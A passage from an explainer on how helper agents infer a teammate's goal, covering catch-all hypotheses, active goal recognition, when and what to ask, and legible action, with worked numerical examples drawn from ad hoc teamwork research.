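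The weights 0.986, 0.017 and 1 add up to 2.003, so the agent assigns a probability of 0.986 ÷ 2.003 = 49% to A, 1% to B and 50% to the catch-all. It is no longer almost certain of A, which nobody is doing. The result depends on the prior, though. If the designer had given the catch-all a prior of only 1%, its probability after these moves would be 2%.

This catch-all would not have helped if the teammate had moved left 95 times. A predicts that record badly, but equal chances predict it even worse, so A would beat the catch-all by about 11 million to 1. A more flexible catch-all could initially treat every proportion of left moves as equally likely, then update those probabilities after each move. It would beat A by more than 10^13 to 1 after 95 left moves. After 55, however, its probability would be only 17%, compared with 82% for A, because it spreads its initial probability over many proportions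 that turn out to be wrong.

A catch-all hypothesis doesn't specify what any action is worth, so the agent can't use it to decide how to help, whatever it predicts. If the agent ignores the catch-all when choosing an action, the remaining odds are about 58 to 1 for A, and the agent again acts as if it were 98% sure. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent should do when the catch-all becomes likely, such as stopping, asking, or doing only work that is easy to undo.

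### Acting to find out

Some mistakes persist because the agent never does anything that would expose them. The newcomer in the library, for instance, never tried sorting the books by author. Suppose it expects a librarian who wants them by subject to go along with sorting by author 20% of the time, and one who wants them by author to go along 90% of the time. It tries sorting by author, and the librarian goes along three times in a row. The odds for sorting by subject fall from 51 to 1 to

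51 × (0.2 ÷ 0.9)^3 = 0.56 to 1,

or 36%. If the newcomer had been right about the task, the test would have cost some misplaced books.

Research on active goal recognition studies how an observer should gather such evidence. The main example in *Active Goal Recognition* is a robot that has to clean the bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen and open the right one of two doors for a person. It can see the person only when they are in its line of sight, so it has to decide when to interrupt its own work to look. The paper treats this as a POMDP in which the person's position and goal are hidden, with penalties for working, looking and naming the wrong goal. In preliminary experiments, the best behaviour balanced looking against working.

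Shvo and McIlraith's 2020 paper, also called *Active Goal Recognition*, describes an observer that can sense, act and intervene, and that uses landmarks to eliminate goals. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observer acts to reduce its uncertainty about the goal when it can see only part of the situation. The 2025 paper also describes work by Gall, Ruml and Keren in which the observer changes the environment to make a person reveal their goal sooner. For example, blocking a corridor that leads to two destinations could have this effect if the remaining routes diverge at the first step.

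An observer that acts only to reduce its uncertainty has little reason to look again once it is nearly certain of the team's task, even if it is wrong. To find such a mistake, it has to check predictions that it expects to hold. It has a reason to do this if it keeps some probability on a catch-all hypothesis, which says that the task is none of the ones it has considered.

### When is a question worth asking?

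Asking a teammate can be quicker than watching. When the warehouse robot thinks the two bays are equally likely, it tapes boxes and earns 4 per decision. With a reliable answer, it would carry the boxes to the right bay and earn 10, so the answer is worth 6. If the robot is 90% sure of the north bay, it expects to earn 8.2 by going there, so the answer seems worth only 1.8. If asking reduces the team's reward by 3, the robot asks at even odds but not at 90%.

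This is the right decision if the 90% is accurate. But if the robot is right only 60% of the time when it is 90% sure, going north earns 2.8 on average, and the answer is really worth 7.2. Overconfident agents therefore ask too little and can skip the most valuable questions. An answer is also worth more when more decisions depend on it. With ten boxes to carry, even the robot that is 90% sure should value the answer at 18 and ask.

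At even odds, an answer that is 80% accurate, as in HOTSPOT, would be worth 2.4 per decision, compared with 6 for a fully reliable one. If the robot is already 90% sure of the north bay, the less reliable answer is worth nothing for a single decision, because going north has the highest expected value whatever the answer is. Even an answer pointing to the south bay lowers the robot's belief in the north bay only to 69%.

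When a person's goal is unclear, an AI assistant must also decide whether a question is worth the interruption. A model that is overconfident early on, like those Gusmão and colleagues tested, would tend not to ask early questions. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) doesn't test this decision because it allows unlimited questions. *MindHelper* (2026) comes closer to testing it by counting unnecessary help as an error.

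### Choosing the moment and the question

Mirsky, Macke and colleagues (2020), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, study when an ad hoc agent should ask a teammate a question. In their test domain, a worker walks to one of several workstations, and a fetcher must bring the right tool there. The fetcher can watch the worker or ask where it is going.

In an example from Mirsky and colleagues, a physician's goal may remain unclear to a helper during steps 1 to 9, while the helper's routes to the possible goals separate at step 6. During the first five steps, the helper can move in the right direction without knowing the goal, and the physician may reveal it without being asked. From step 6, a wrong guess sends the helper the wrong way. The helper should therefore ask between steps 6 and 9, preferably at step 6. Mirsky and colleagues compared this rule with never asking, asking at the start and asking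 at a random time, in 100 layouts of a 50 × 50 grid. They concluded that the value of communication depends significantly on timing.

Step 9 is the worst case, and the physician may reveal the goal much earlier. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) replaces the worst case with the expected number of steps until the teammate does something consistent with only one of two goals. In the paper's example, one goal is four squares to the right of the teammate and one up, and the other is four to the right and three down. A teammate heading for the upper goal takes five steps, and only the step up reveals the goal. If all shortest paths are equally likely, that step comes third on average and fifth at worst. A teammate heading for the lower goal takes seven steps, three of them down, and the first step down comes second on average.

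The fetcher uses these averages to estimate how much a question would save:

value of a question = expected extra cost without the answer − expected extra cost with it.

The agent asks a question only if the benefit outweighs the downside of asking. Each question has the form "Is your goal one of these stations?", and a search program chooses which stations to include.

Macke and colleagues tested this on 100 layouts of a 20 × 20 grid with 50 stations. Each question carried a penalty of 0.5, plus a further penalty for each station it included. With no penalty per station, the method did about as well as simpler rules that also used some information about the goals, but it did much better than them as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 0.5 per station, it asked 23% fewer questions than with none. The preparation took several hours per layout on average, though the fetcher can do this before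 it meets the worker.

Macke and colleagues show how a fetcher can efficiently resolve uncertainty about a worker's destination, but their fetcher wouldn't question a mistaken inference once it was certain. Its rule for updating its belief relies on the worker answering truthfully and taking a shortest path, as the worker in their study always did. The fetcher eliminates a station as soon as the worker takes a step that isn't on a shortest path there. If a real worker took one wrong turn, the fetcher could eliminate the true destination, become certain of another one and so not ask.

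### What the teammate can do

A teammate can prevent some mistakes by choosing actions that make its goal clear, which researchers call *legible action*. In the grid example, a teammate heading for the upper goal can take the step up first. This doesn't lengthen its path, but the helper knows the goal after one step instead of an average of three. Even a detour with a penalty of 1 is worthwhile if it avoids a question with a penalty of 3.

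The helper needs to know whether its teammate is doing this. If it expects every teammate to take the revealing step first, a step to the right would seem to rule out both goals. But a teammate who picks a shortest path at random steps right first 80% of the time when heading for the upper goal and 57% of the time when heading for the lower one.

Teammates can correct a wrong guess more easily if they know what the helper believes. The robot could announce that it is taking the boxes north instead of asking where they go. Its teammate then has to respond only if this is wrong. If a reply takes 3 units of effort and the robot is right 90% of the time, replying to announcements takes 0.3 units on average, compared with 3 for answering a question.

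The robot can conclude more from silence when objecting is easy. If people object to a wrong guess 90% of the time and never to a right one, silence multiplies the odds that the guess is right by 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. If objecting is so much trouble that they do it only 20% of the time, silence multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The accommodating librarian is closer to the second case.

Objections can also show that the true task is missing from the robot's list. If a teammate stops the robot on its way to the north bay and then again on its way to the south bay, asking which of the two is right won't help. An open question, such as "Where do these boxes go?", can reveal a third destination, if the robot understands the answer and knows how to get there.
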